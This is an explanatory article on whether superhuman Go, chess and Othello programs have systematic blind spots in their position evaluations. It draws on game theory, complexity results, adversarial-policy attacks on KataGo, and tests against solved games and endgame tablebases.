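# Blind spots in superhuman game programs and the reliability of their evaluations

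## What does it mean for an evaluation of a position to be right?

Computer programs play chess, Go, shogi and Othello better than any human. They also score each position in a game, for example as a 93 percent chance that Black wins or an advantage to White worth a pawn and a half. Players and commentators treat these scores as the best judgement available, but they can rarely check them, because nobody has proved who is winning in most chess or Go positions.

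Superhuman game programs sometimes evaluate positions very wrongly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, although human amateurs could beat the attacking program. Such results raise the question of whether superhuman programs have blind spots, meaning recognisable classes of positions that they repeatedly and confidently misjudge. Answering it requires a standard of rightness that does not depend on anyone's opinion, and these games have one, at least in principle.

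### The value of a position

Chess and Go involve no chance or hidden information, and under suitable rules against repetition every game ends. In such games, each position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly, called its game-theoretic value, which one finds by reasoning backwards from finished games. In a small invented example, Black is to move and the result is the final margin, with positive numbers good for Black.

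| Black plays | White replies | What follows | Margin for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | the game ends | +9 |
| A | a2 | Black chooses between two endings | −3 or −7 |
| B | b1 | the game ends | +1 |
| B | b2 | the game ends | +2 |

The calculation starts at the bottom. After A and a2, Black picks the smaller loss, so that position is worth −3. One step earlier, White chooses and wants the margin low, so White answers A with a2, which makes A worth −3, and answers B with b1, which makes B worth +1. Black therefore plays B, and the whole position is worth +1. The +9 doesn't affect the answer because a perfect opponent never allows it. A judge who averaged White's two replies would value A at +3 and B at +1.5, and would recommend A, which loses.

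Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes the same procedure as a formula. If the game is over at position p, then V(p) is the final result. Otherwise

V(p) = the maximum, over all legal moves m, of −V(p·m)

where p·m is the position after move m, and V always counts from the side of the player whose turn it is. The minus sign is there because the turn passes with each move, and what is worth 3 to one player is worth −3 to the other.

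A position's value depends on what counts as the result. If only winning matters, +1 and +2 in the table are equivalent, and White has no reason to prefer b1. A program can be right about the winner but wrong about the margin. Takizawa treats Othello scored by margin and Othello scored as win, draw or loss as different games, which may have different best moves.

### How much a solved game proves

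Researchers cannot apply the formula to every position in a large game, so they grade a solution by how much of the game it covers. An ultra-weak solution gives the value of the starting position but not necessarily a way to achieve it. The standard example is the board game Hex, which cannot end in a draw and in which an extra stone never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy, so both players would win. This contradiction means that the first player must have a winning strategy, but the proof does not identify a winning move.

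A weak solution of a game proves the result of perfect play and gives a strategy that secures it from the start. Checkers has a weak solution, and *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) announced one for Othello on the standard board, which has an estimated 10^28 positions. The paper reports that perfect play leads to a draw and that a program following the solution from the first move never loses. Othello programs had already been superhuman for years, but they had not settled what the result of perfect play was.

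Only a strong solution gives the value of every position that legal play can reach. The usual way to build one is retrograde analysis. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes this as working backward from the end states until a database holds the value of every position. Connect Four has a strong solution, but Othello does not. Even on a reduced 6×6 Othello board, Takizawa tried to list every reachable position and ran out of storage after more than four trillion.

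The grade of a solution determines which of a program's evaluations can be checked against it. A weak solution of Othello need not contain the value of a position reached through mistakes by both players. Takizawa proposes an intermediate grade, semi-strong, which covers every position that can arise when at least one player plays perfectly, but this still leaves out positions that arise only when both players err. Testing a program on arbitrary positions requires an oracle, a solver or database that returns the exact value of any given position. Such oracles exist for Connect Four and for chess endings with up to seven pieces on the board.

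### The rules of Go, as far as they matter here

Full-sized Go has no oracle and no solution of any grade, and it is the game in which researchers have studied the failures of strong programs most closely. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 by 19, or passing. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board.

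Whether a group survives usually depends on its eyes, the empty spaces it encloses. If a group has one small eye, the opponent can fill the liberties outside, then play inside the eye and capture everything. This fails if the group has two separate eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. SmartGo's *What is Go?* also describes false eyes, which look like real ones but don't protect the group, because the opponent can capture some of the surrounding stones separately.

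Another rule, superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. This prevents endless cycles of capture and recapture. The legal moves therefore depend on the history of the game, so a "position" in Go, strictly speaking, includes the boards that came before it.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Under area scoring, as notes from the University of Alberta define it, a player's score is the number of points her stones occupy plus the empty points that reach only her colour. White usually receives extra points, called komi, to offset Black's advantage of moving first, and a fractional komi rules out ties. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and puts several handicap stones on the board before White's first move.

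Human Go players stop early by agreeing which groups are dead, meaning beyond rescue, and removing them without playing out the capture. Computer games commonly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, a compact formal version of the rules of Go, under which dead stones count unless they are captured. *The game of Go*, the page that sets out these rules, allows removal by agreement as a practical shortcut. A program playing without that shortcut can lose on a board that two humans would score as its win.

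### What the program's number is a prediction of

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the classic design of a game program as a search function, which looks ahead through possible continuations, and an evaluation function, which assigns a number to a position. For decades programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand, assigning values to features such as a rook or a safe king. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, which replaced the handwritten function with a neural network that learned from nothing except the rules. KataGo follows the same pattern.

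The network takes in a position and gives two outputs. One, the policy network, is a list of probabilities over the legal moves, a first guess at which are worth considering. The other, the value network, is a single number v that estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. (Both usually share one network and are then called its policy head and value head.)

The tree search then refines the network's initial estimates by running many short simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path through the tree of continuations, favoring moves that the policy network rates highly, that have done well in earlier simulations and that have few visits so far. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes that value in the averages of the moves that led there. Each such extension is a visit. When the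 search ends, the program usually plays the move with the most visits. Because the search averages values, a move can look good at first even if one of the replies to it is bad for the player who made it. In the example above, move A looks fine until the simulations begin to concentrate on a2.

The program trains by self-play, playing complete games against copies of itself and using the search for both sides. Each finished game has a result z of −1, 0 or +1. Training moves the network's policy output towards the search's visit distribution, and moves v towards z by reducing the squared error (z − v)². The prediction that minimises squared error is an average, so the ideal value network outputs, for a position s, the average of z over the self-play games that pass through s.

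That average need not equal the game-theoretic value. If we count only wins and losses in the table, and the copy playing White finds the refutation a2 after move A in one game out of ten, Black wins the other nine. A perfectly trained value network then gives Black 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8, although the true value of the position is −1. The network correctly forecasts games between these particular players, as it was trained to do, but its evaluation is wrong about who is winning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) draws the same distinction between estimating the return of a fixed way of acting and finding the best way of acting. A value network does the former.

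The gap can close if the copies learn to play a2, because Black's results after A then get worse and the target falls towards −1. But the two quantities are guaranteed to be equal only if both copies play perfectly from the position onward. Positions that self-play never produces have no target, so the network's output for them is an extrapolation from other positions.

A program can misjudge positions and still beat everyone. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) defines superhuman play as results that exceed human level or strong practical baselines, and perfect play as choosing an optimal move from every legal position. AlphaZero has met the first standard but not the second. In a 100-game Go match against an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, it won 60 games and lost 40, 19 as White and 21 as Black. Go as AlphaZero played it has no draws, so with perfect play one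 colour must win from the empty board. Nobody knows which colour that is, but AlphaZero lost at least 19 of its 50 games with it, all of which a perfect player would have won. In chess it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the previous year's champion program, but that is weaker evidence of perfection than it looks, because a misjudgement in a position that Stockfish never reached would not have affected the results.

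### Uncertain, wrong, systematically wrong, exploitable

Suppose a Go program gives Black a 60 percent chance of winning from some position. With ties excluded, the game-theoretic value is a win or a loss, so 60 percent cannot be exactly right, but it would be odd to call it a mistake because the number expresses uncertainty about the result. The program's 60 percent estimates are well calibrated if Black wins about 60 percent of games from positions given that estimate, which cannot be determined from a single position.

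An evaluation is wrong when it favours the side that loses under perfect play, and the error is worse the higher the probability it gives that side. For example, an evaluation that gives Black a 98 percent chance of winning is clearly wrong if White can win by force. Proving this requires an oracle or a line of play that wins against every defence. A lost game is not enough, because the program may have judged the position correctly and blundered later. A wrong evaluation also does not always lead to a wrong move, because a program that underrates all of its options by the same amount still picks the best one.

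A single error of this kind could be an accident. Errors are systematic, and are called a blind spot, when the program is wrong in the same direction across many positions that share a feature someone can describe. Evidence of a blind spot therefore has to be a collection of positions, preferably including some that the researcher constructed after describing the feature.

Whether an evaluation is right is a separate question from whether an opponent can exploit the program. A program may misjudge a whole family of positions that its own style of play never allows to arise. Conversely, a program that always answers the same moves in the same way, and loses once, will lose again to anyone who repeats those moves, even if it has no general weakness. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) found an exploitable error when they trained an attacker against their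 own copy of AlphaZero in Go. The attacker filled the board until AlphaZero passed, then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on score. AlphaZero's value network had rated passing as a certain win. In one case a longer search lowered the estimate to 0.23, on a scale where 1 is a win and 0 a loss, but passing had by then received so many visits that the program passed anyway. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the game, so the evaluation was wrong under the rules in force but might have been right for Go as people play it.

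Game theorists measure the opponent's opportunity by exploitability. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it as the value of the game minus the worst-case payoff of a strategy. For a fixed way of playing π,

exploitability(π) = V − the minimum, over all opposing strategies σ, of u(π, σ)

where V is the value of the game to the player using π and u(π, σ) is that player's average result against σ. In games where the two seats differ, one averages over both.

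In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0. A player who always chooses rock scores −1 per round against an opponent who always chooses paper, so that player's exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1 per round, the maximum. If a player chooses rock 20 percent of the time, paper 20 percent and scissors 60 percent, the opponent's best response is always rock, which wins 60 percent of the rounds and loses 20 percent. The opponent gains 0.4 per round on average, so the exploitability is 0.4. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, but also gains nothing on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

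Both of the flawed strategies come from a field of 43 programs assembled for matches of 1,000 rounds in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023). Ranking players by average strength can give a different order from ranking them by worst-case strength. PhasenBott gained an average of 232 points per match against the field, ahead of Biopic with 196. But PhasenBott lost 112 points to its toughest opponent, while Biopic lost only 37 to its own.

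Exploitability is a crude measure in Go and chess. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one brilliant line and a program that resigns on the first move are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find a way to win. Go has roughly 10^172 possible states, too many to calculate exploitability exactly, so Wang and colleagues treat an attacker's success as a lower bound, since the best possible opponent does at least as well. An attacker's failure is much harder to interpret. In chess, the attacker trained by Timbers and colleagues beat an early version of their AlphaZero copy but found no way to beat later ones. Those later versions were not especially strong (the fully trained one could not beat Stockfish above level 5), and the researchers' explanation was that the attacker had nothing to learn from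 because it had never won a game.

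## Does the complexity of a game guarantee that every evaluator is wrong somewhere?

Before describing their attack on KataGo, Wang and colleagues gave a general reason to expect weaknesses in it. They wrote that the program "must have weak spots" because optimal play is intractable in a game as complex as Go. If that reasoning holds, nobody needs an experiment to know that every Go or chess program misjudges some positions. A fuller version of the argument, which goes further than they did, runs like this:

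1. Go and chess are too large for anyone to solve in practice.
2. A program's evaluations of unsolved positions are therefore uncertain.
3. Because they are uncertain, some of them are wrong.
4. The wrong evaluations are wrong in a systematic way.
5. An opponent can exploit the systematic errors.

Wang and colleagues claimed only that weak spots exist. They added that these could be hard to find, since self-play tends to expose the easy exploits and train the program to resist them. The rest of the argument depends on assumptions that don't follow from the size of the game.

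### The size of the games

Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 or about 1.7 × 10^172 arrangements. *Number of Go positions computed at last* (Tromp, 2016) reports an exact count of the legal ones, about 2.08 × 10^170, or 1.2 percent of the total. In the rest, some group has no liberties. For chess, the best figure is an estimate. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp) derives this estimate from two million random positions, each checked to see if a legal game could lead to it. A machine that checked 10^18 chess positions per second would need about 10^19 years to check them all, roughly a billion times the age of the universe.

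These numbers rule out a complete table of values, but they are a poor guide to how hard the games are to solve. When a member of a computer Go mailing list asked whether the count was a useful clue to how hard Go is to solve, Tromp replied "No clue, literally".

A proof of the result from the starting position can leave out most of the possible games. Suppose each player has b choices per turn and the game lasts d moves, which gives b^d possible games. A proof that White can at least draw needs only one good move at each of White's turns, but it must cover every possible move at each of Black's. That leaves about b^(d/2) lines, the square root of the total. A second proof of the same size shows that White can do no better. Applying this very roughly to the number of chess positions gives 2 × √(4.8 × 10^44), or about 4 × 10^22. That is still a huge computation, but it is smaller than the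 full count by a factor of about 10^22.

The other reason is that a large game can have a simple pattern. Fraenkel (2006) objected to the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. He pointed out that moderately sized games of Nim have more moves than chess but a very easy winning strategy. "Too large to solve" therefore means too large for known methods, and counting the moves can't prove that no better method exists.

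### What the hardness theorems prove

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Standard chess and Go boards have fixed sizes, 8×8 and 19×19, so theorists define generalised games on n×n boards. The survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes the version of chess that Fraenkel and Lichtenstein analysed in 1981. Each side has one king and more of the other pieces as the board grows, and the task is to determine who wins from any given position. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved this problem EXPTIME-complete, and Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, according to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018).

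EXPTIME is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in at most 2^p(n) steps, where p(n) is a polynomial such as n² or 5n³. A problem in the class is complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Some EXPTIME problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the complete ones, including generalised chess and Go, have none either. Any single program whose running time grows only polynomially with the board size must therefore fail on some positions at infinitely many board sizes. If it failed at only finitely many sizes, a programmer could store the correct answers for those sizes and get a polynomial-time program that was always right.

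That guarantee of error applies only to boards that grow without limit. A fixed board has a finite number of positions, so a table of their values exists mathematically, even if nobody can build it. A program that looked up its answers in this table would have a fixed maximum running time. The growth rate also doesn't determine how many steps an algorithm needs at a particular board size. At n = 19, an exponential algorithm that takes 2^(n/100) steps needs only one or two, while a polynomial algorithm that takes n^100 steps needs about 10^128.

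Even for growing boards, the result depends on seemingly minor rules. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete for Exponential Space* (2026) reviews the results for chess. If the game is drawn after a polynomial number of moves without progress, much as under the fifty-move rule, generalised chess becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory. Most researchers believe that its hardest problems take more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it, so the guarantee is not unconditional for the version closest to real chess. If the rules instead forbid any repetition of a position, generalised chess becomes EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Robson's proof for Go does not carry over to superko, the rule in KataGo's games. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper's own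 result is that Go under Chinese rules is EXPSPACE-complete when the problem includes a compressed record of the earlier play.

The proofs also rely on strange positions. Fraenkel (1996) noted in *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess*, a survey of combinatorial games, that the hardness results for chess, Go, Hex and Othello concern "carefully concocted" midgame or endgame positions. The starting position is simple and symmetrical, and deciding who wins from it might be easier.

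The theorems rule out only a single fast program for all board sizes, but a developer could train a separate neural network for each size, with no limit on the computation used in training. Whether such networks could evaluate every position correctly while growing only polynomially with board size is an open question, because nobody has proved that polynomial-size circuits can't solve every EXPTIME problem.

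### Counting the functions a network can compute

A different argument does apply to the ordinary 19×19 board. A network stored in B bits has at most 2^B possible settings of its weights, so with a fixed architecture and search procedure it can compute at most 2^B different functions. If N is the number of positions and each one is either a win or a loss for the player to move, there are 2^N ways to label them all. A network with 100 million weights of 32 bits each has B = 3.2 × 10^9, while N is about 2 × 10^170. The share of labellings that such a network can reproduce is therefore at most

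2^B / 2^N = 2^(3.2 × 10^9 − 2 × 10^170)

which is zero for any practical purpose. Tolerating some mistakes barely changes this. If a network counts as good enough when it gets 90 percent of positions right, each network covers about 2^(0.47N) labellings, and covering all of them would still take about 0.53N bits, or 10^170.

The calculation is correct, but it is about labellings in general. If someone chose the winner of each Go position by tossing a coin, no network could learn the result. The actual winners, though, follow from the rules, and the calculation does not show that a network can't learn them.

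Nim shows how badly the inference can fail. As Freiberger (2014), in *Play to win with Nim*, describes it, the game starts with any number of coins arranged in any number of heaps. Each player in turn removes one or more coins from a single heap, and in the normal version whoever takes the last coin wins. To find the winner, write the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and put a 1 beneath each column that contains an odd number of 1s and a 0 beneath the others. The resulting number is the nim-sum. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

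| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 |
| Nim-sum | 010 |

The player to move can win exactly when the nim-sum is not zero, a result that Brilliant, an educational site, credits to C. Bouton. Here the nim-sum is 2, so the player to move can win by reducing the heap of 3 to 1. This leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with an even number of 1s in every column.

The rule works because every move changes exactly one heap and so alters at least one column. Any move from a position with nim-sum zero therefore makes it non-zero. From a non-zero position, a player can always restore zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and shrinking it so that every column becomes even. The player who keeps restoring zero eventually takes the last coin, because an empty table has nim-sum zero.

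Now take Nim with 170 heaps of up to nine coins each. It has 10^170 positions, close to the number in Go, and the same counting argument would show that no storable program could label them. Yet the rule above labels every one correctly and fits in a few lines of code. (Whether a network can learn such a rule from self-play is a separate question, which experiments on Nim address.)

Go has a short exact description as well. Its rules fit on a page, and the formula for V(p) turns them into a small program that would return the true value of every position if it had unlimited time and working memory. An exact evaluator for Go can therefore be small enough to store, but nobody knows whether one exists that is also fast enough to use.

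Fraenkel considers a hidden easy strategy for chess unlikely, mainly because of the EXPTIME result. That result concerns boards of growing size, so it only makes the conclusion plausible for the ordinary board, but other evidence also supports it. Nim is easy because its heaps are independent, so a player can analyse them separately and combine the answers. Fraenkel uses Wythoff's game to show how easily this independence is lost. It has two heaps, and a player may also take the same number of coins from both at once. The lost positions still follow a known pattern, but nobody has found a fast general method for the other values needed to combine this game with others. Regions of a Go board are not always independent either, since stones in one corner can decide a fight in the opposite one. Othello was weakly solved by an enormous search rather than by finding a neat rule.

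### From uncertain to wrong

An unproved evaluation can still be correct, just as a student who guesses every answer on a true-or-false test may get full marks. Showing that an evaluator is wrong somewhere therefore takes more than showing that it is uncertain, and the intractability of optimal play is not always enough.

Fraenkel gives an example of a game that is easy to evaluate and hard to play. Player 1 names a composite number x1, player 2 names x2, player 1 names x3, and player 2 names x4, all positive whole numbers. Player 2 wins if

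x1 = (x2 + 1)(x4 + 1)

and x3 has no effect. Since x1 is composite, suitable factors always exist, so player 2 has a winning strategy from the start. Once player 2 has named x2, a single division shows whether the win is still available. A simple program can therefore evaluate every position without error. But if x1 is the product of two very large primes, player 2 has to factor it to find a winning move, and no known method does this in a reasonable time. In practice, Fraenkel observes, the loser wins.

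In Go, a fast and flawless evaluator would make fast perfect play possible. A player never has more than 362 options, the 361 points and a pass, so a program could evaluate the result of each legal move and choose one that keeps the win. This would be perfect play because superko ensures that the game ends. If fast perfect play on the 19×19 board is impossible, then a fast flawless evaluator is impossible too, but nobody has proved that such play is impossible.

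Actual games are better evidence than complexity that an evaluator is wrong somewhere. AlphaZero lost to AlphaGo Zero with both colours, so whichever colour wins under perfect play, it lost at least one game that it could have won from the start. At some turn in that game, it chose a losing move when a winning one was available. Unless it chose a move it had rated lower, it had misjudged at least one of the two.

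Go has so many positions that it is very hard for an evaluator to avoid errors altogether. An evaluator that failed on only one position in 10^100 would still misjudge about 2 × 10^70 legal positions. Only an exact rule, like the one for Nim, would eliminate every error, and there is no sign that any Go program has learned one. Every existing Go evaluator is therefore almost certainly wrong somewhere, although this has not been proved and does not follow from a theorem about complexity.

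### Why the errors of a learned evaluator cluster

The argument so far does not imply that the errors form a pattern. If someone flipped one entry in a million at random in a huge table of correct values, the table would be wrong in a vast number of places, but the mistakes would have nothing in common and no description would pick them out.

A learned evaluator instead applies a single function to all positions. The hypothetical network with 3.2 × 10^9 bits has fewer than one bit for every 10^160 positions, so it cannot store a separate evaluation for each. It has to evaluate a new position by the features it shares with positions from training. This lets the network play well on boards it has never seen, but if it mistakes a dead arrangement of stones for a live one, it will tend to repeat the mistake wherever that arrangement occurs.

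Suppose the misjudged arrangement occupies 25 points in a corner. The other 336 points can be filled in 3^336 ways, or about 10^160. Even if only one in a hundred is legal, about 10^158 positions contain the arrangement. In many of them the arrangement won't affect the result, because one side is far ahead elsewhere, but the number left is still astronomically large.

Reinforcement learning theory reflects the same difference between tables and networks. Rawat notes that its algorithms have no global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case, where the program keeps a separate entry for each state. They can also settle on inferior ways of acting without any diagnostic sign. Correcting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, but every correction to a network changes weights that other positions use, so an improvement in one place can cause damage in another. A family of positions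 that is rare in training also has little influence on the result.

Shared errors also weaken the protection that comes from search. A tree search averages many evaluations, which helps most when their errors are independent. If each of n evaluations has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose each evaluation's error has standard deviation σ = 0.2 and the search averages n = 800 evaluations. If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average is typically off by about 0.007. With ρ = 0.5 it is off by about 0.14, and more visits would not reduce the error below that. The positions in a search tree descend from the same board and usually share most of its stones, so their errors are likely to be highly correlated when the network misevaluates a group that stays on the board throughout.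 Real searches do not weight all positions equally, but the error those positions share remains.

Separately trained programs may share errors too. Wang and colleagues found that their attack on KataGo also worked, without further training, against other superhuman Go programs.

The clustering of errors makes blind spots likely but does not guarantee them. A compact function can have an isolated error. For example, a program could apply the Nim rule everywhere except in one position, where it gives the opposite answer. Errors can also cluster around features that no person could recognise or describe, or favour Black in half the cases and White in the other half, and neither pattern would count as a blind spot. Whether a particular program has a blind spot has to be tested by experiment.

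### Errors that never cost a game

An evaluator can have systematic errors that no opponent can exploit. For example, a player could follow the weak solution of Othello from the first move and use a very poor evaluator for every position outside it. This player would misjudge whole classes of positions but never lose a game from the standard start, because its own correct play would keep those positions from arising.

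Chess programs have a natural version of this protection. A pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes another piece, usually a queen, and in most legal positions both sides have promoted several pawns. Without promotions there are only about 4 × 10^37 positions by one estimate, roughly one in ten million of the total. An evaluator could be wrong about nearly every legal chess position and still be right about almost all those that occur in serious games. For the same reason, an error rate over random legal positions would be a poor measure of how a program performs in play.

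Search corrects other errors before they affect the choice of move. If the network's evaluation misses a capture, the search may play out the capture and, within a few moves, reach positions that the network evaluates correctly. This works when the consequences appear within the part of the tree that the search explores and the network does not repeat the error in the later positions. Both conditions could fail for a group whose capture takes fifty moves and which the network rates as safe until the end.

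Some errors survive search and are within an opponent's reach, but the opponent still has to find them. If a program always gives the same reply to the same moves, an attacker needs only one winning sequence, and one exists whenever the program falls short of perfect play in a game that perfect play would win. But with 250 choices at each of a hundred turns, there are about 10^240 sequences. An attacker cannot try them one by one, and may learn little from lost games about which sequences came close to winning.

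## How do strong programs do when the right answer is known?

With an oracle, researchers can grade every move a program makes, including bad moves that no opponent punished. Kong and colleagues did this with AlphaZero-style agents trained on two small games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into an upright grid with seven columns, and the first to line up four wins. Over 60 self-play games, the agents chose a move the oracle rated best on 1,700 of 2,165 turns, or 78.5 percent. On average, they first departed from the oracle at about the second move. On 56 positions produced by random play, they matched it 33 times, or 59 percent.

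Some of these mismatches did no harm. The oracle's score rewards fast wins and slow losses, so a move that wins slowly counts as a mismatch if a faster win exists. But in 117 of the 814 positions from these games where the player to move was losing against perfect play, that player went on to win, so the opponent must have made a mistake that changed the result.

Chomp starts from a rectangle of squares. A move removes one square and everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. A move counted as correct only if it kept a forced win. On a 9×10 board, the agents found such a move on 487 of the 800 turns when one existed, or 60.9 percent, and on a 10×11 board they did so on 47.4 percent. The first player can always force a win from the full board, yet the agents opened with a losing move in all 60 games on each board. On square boards, agents of the same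 kind never missed a win in the games that Kong and colleagues traced. Square boards have a symmetry that other rectangles lack, so the first player can win by leaving only the top row and the left column, then mirroring each of the opponent's moves.

### Training on the answers

Kong and colleagues then gave the agents some of the oracle's answers during training. To the two usual error terms, or losses, for the policy and value networks, they added a third, so that training minimised

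policy loss + value loss + λ × oracle loss

where the oracle loss pulls the move probabilities towards the moves that the solver rates best, and λ sets its weight. The search stayed the same.

| Game | Self-play moves matched, plain | With oracle training | Random positions matched, plain | With oracle training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 33 of 56 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 17 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
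| Chomp 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 14 of 35 | 29 of 35 |

On the 10×11 board, the retrained agents played all 60 games perfectly but still chose a wrong move in six of the 35 random positions. They had learned the positions that arise in perfect play better than the others. In Connect Four, the first mismatch came later, at about the sixth move, but every game still had at least one.

These agents are small research models, not comparable to KataGo. Each result comes from three training runs. The Connect Four rate is based on only 56 sampled positions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 71 percent. Kong and colleagues warn against generalising beyond the two games.

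A program can play perfectly and still misjudge positions. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) describes an AlphaZero agent in a game small enough to list every position. With search, the agent played optimally, but its value network misjudged many positions. Some errors were close to the maximum, with the network confidently predicting a loss in a won position or the reverse. The errors were concentrated in positions the agent had rarely or never seen in training.

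### Nim and the difficulty of parity

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and graded it with the nim-sum rule, which identifies the winning moves. They began with five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 coins, then added a sixth of 11 and a seventh of 13. The agents got better at beating their earlier versions, although the seven-heap agent stopped improving after about 420 rounds of training. By then, its policy network's top-ranked move was hardly more likely to be a winning one than a random move.

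The value network predicted the right winner in 90 percent of five-heap Nim positions, just over 60 percent with six heaps and about 50 percent with seven. Predicting a win for the player to move in every position would also score 90 percent with five heaps. For any sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one size of the fifth makes the position lost for the player to move, so only 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost. With seven heaps, the same rule would score at least 92 percent on a uniform sample of positions, far more than the trained network did. This makes 50 percent the wrong baseline, although Zhou and Riis equate it with guessing.

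In a Nim position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven coins from the heap of 9. The policy network assigned 97.4 percent probability to taking eight instead. The value network correctly rated the position after that move as bad for the player who made it, but the search still explored almost nothing else, trying the winning move about nine times in 4.2 million simulations.

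The perfect rule for Nim depends on parity, meaning whether certain counts are odd or even. A neural network learns through many small corrections, which works well when part of a position gives a hint about the result. In chess, for example, an extra queen makes a win more likely whatever else is on the board. Parity gives no such hints, because knowing all but one digit of a random string of 0s and 1s doesn't help predict whether the number of 1s is odd. A network that tracks all but one of the digits does no better than one that tracks none.

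Self-play makes this harder because it labels a won position as a loss whenever the agent misplays it. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) examines the problem of wrong labels separately, and Zhou and Riis cite its finding that a modest share of them can keep a model from learning parity any better than guessing.

To test whether the networks were at fault, Zhou and Riis replaced them with lookup tables and repeated the five-heap training. The table chose correct moves about twice as often as the policy network, but it was no better at predicting the winner. In a second control, each player owned separate heaps and the best strategy was to take one coin at a time, which the network learned within ten rounds. This second result is weaker evidence about parity, because "always take one" is an easy rule in every other way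 too.

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) argues that a network with a fixed amount of computation per move cannot master Nim from the current position alone, but could if it also saw recent positions. A winning player only has to cancel the effect of the opponent's last move, and comparing two successive positions reveals that effect. Kong and colleagues tried the same remedy in Chomp, but it didn't help. They point out that a Chomp move changes a whole area of the board, so comparing two successive positions doesn't reveal a simple correction.

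Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an expert if it plays correctly from every position. In Nim with one heap of two coins and a hundred heaps of one, a champion only needs to memorise the first move, which is to take the heap of two, because no later move can change the result. An expert must also handle positions in which the heap of two remains and some of the single coins are gone, which requires telling whether the number of single coins left is odd or even.

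### Chess endings

Endgame tablebases allow the same test on a superhuman program. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, ran Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, through nine types of ending with three or four pieces, including the kings. They used every position in which the player to move could spoil a win or a draw, and counted a mistake each time the program did. They tested a weak network from early in training and a strong one, each without search and with a search of 400 simulations.

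With three pieces, the strong network made five mistakes by itself and none with search. The totals for the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions, are:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

The strong network with search made 714 mistakes, or about one in every 29,000 positions. More than half came in endings where each side has a king and a pawn.

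The strong network erred more often in rare kinds of position. When a queen faces a rook, only 3.4 percent of the tested positions are draws, and without search the network misplayed about 2 percent of those draws, a much higher rate than for the wins. It also erred more often at distances from checkmate that few positions share. This suggests that the network had too few examples of the positions it missed, but Haque and colleagues did not count how often those positions occurred in training. Adding search removed the mistakes whose consequences came soon, but some with later consequences remained.

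A few positions show that search can either correct the network's choice or make it worse. In one of them, two king moves win and a third only draws. The network rated the drawing move highest, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to switch to a winning move. In another, the network alone favoured the winning move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations switched to a drawing move because the value network overrated it.

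Looking one move ahead can be enough to correct a wrong evaluation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) includes a position with a forced win that begins with a queen sacrifice. A chess network without search gave the winning side a 12.3 percent chance of winning before the sacrifice and 100 percent after it. Much longer searches can still fail on composed puzzles. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela missed a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions, 92.5 percent of which followed from a different first move.

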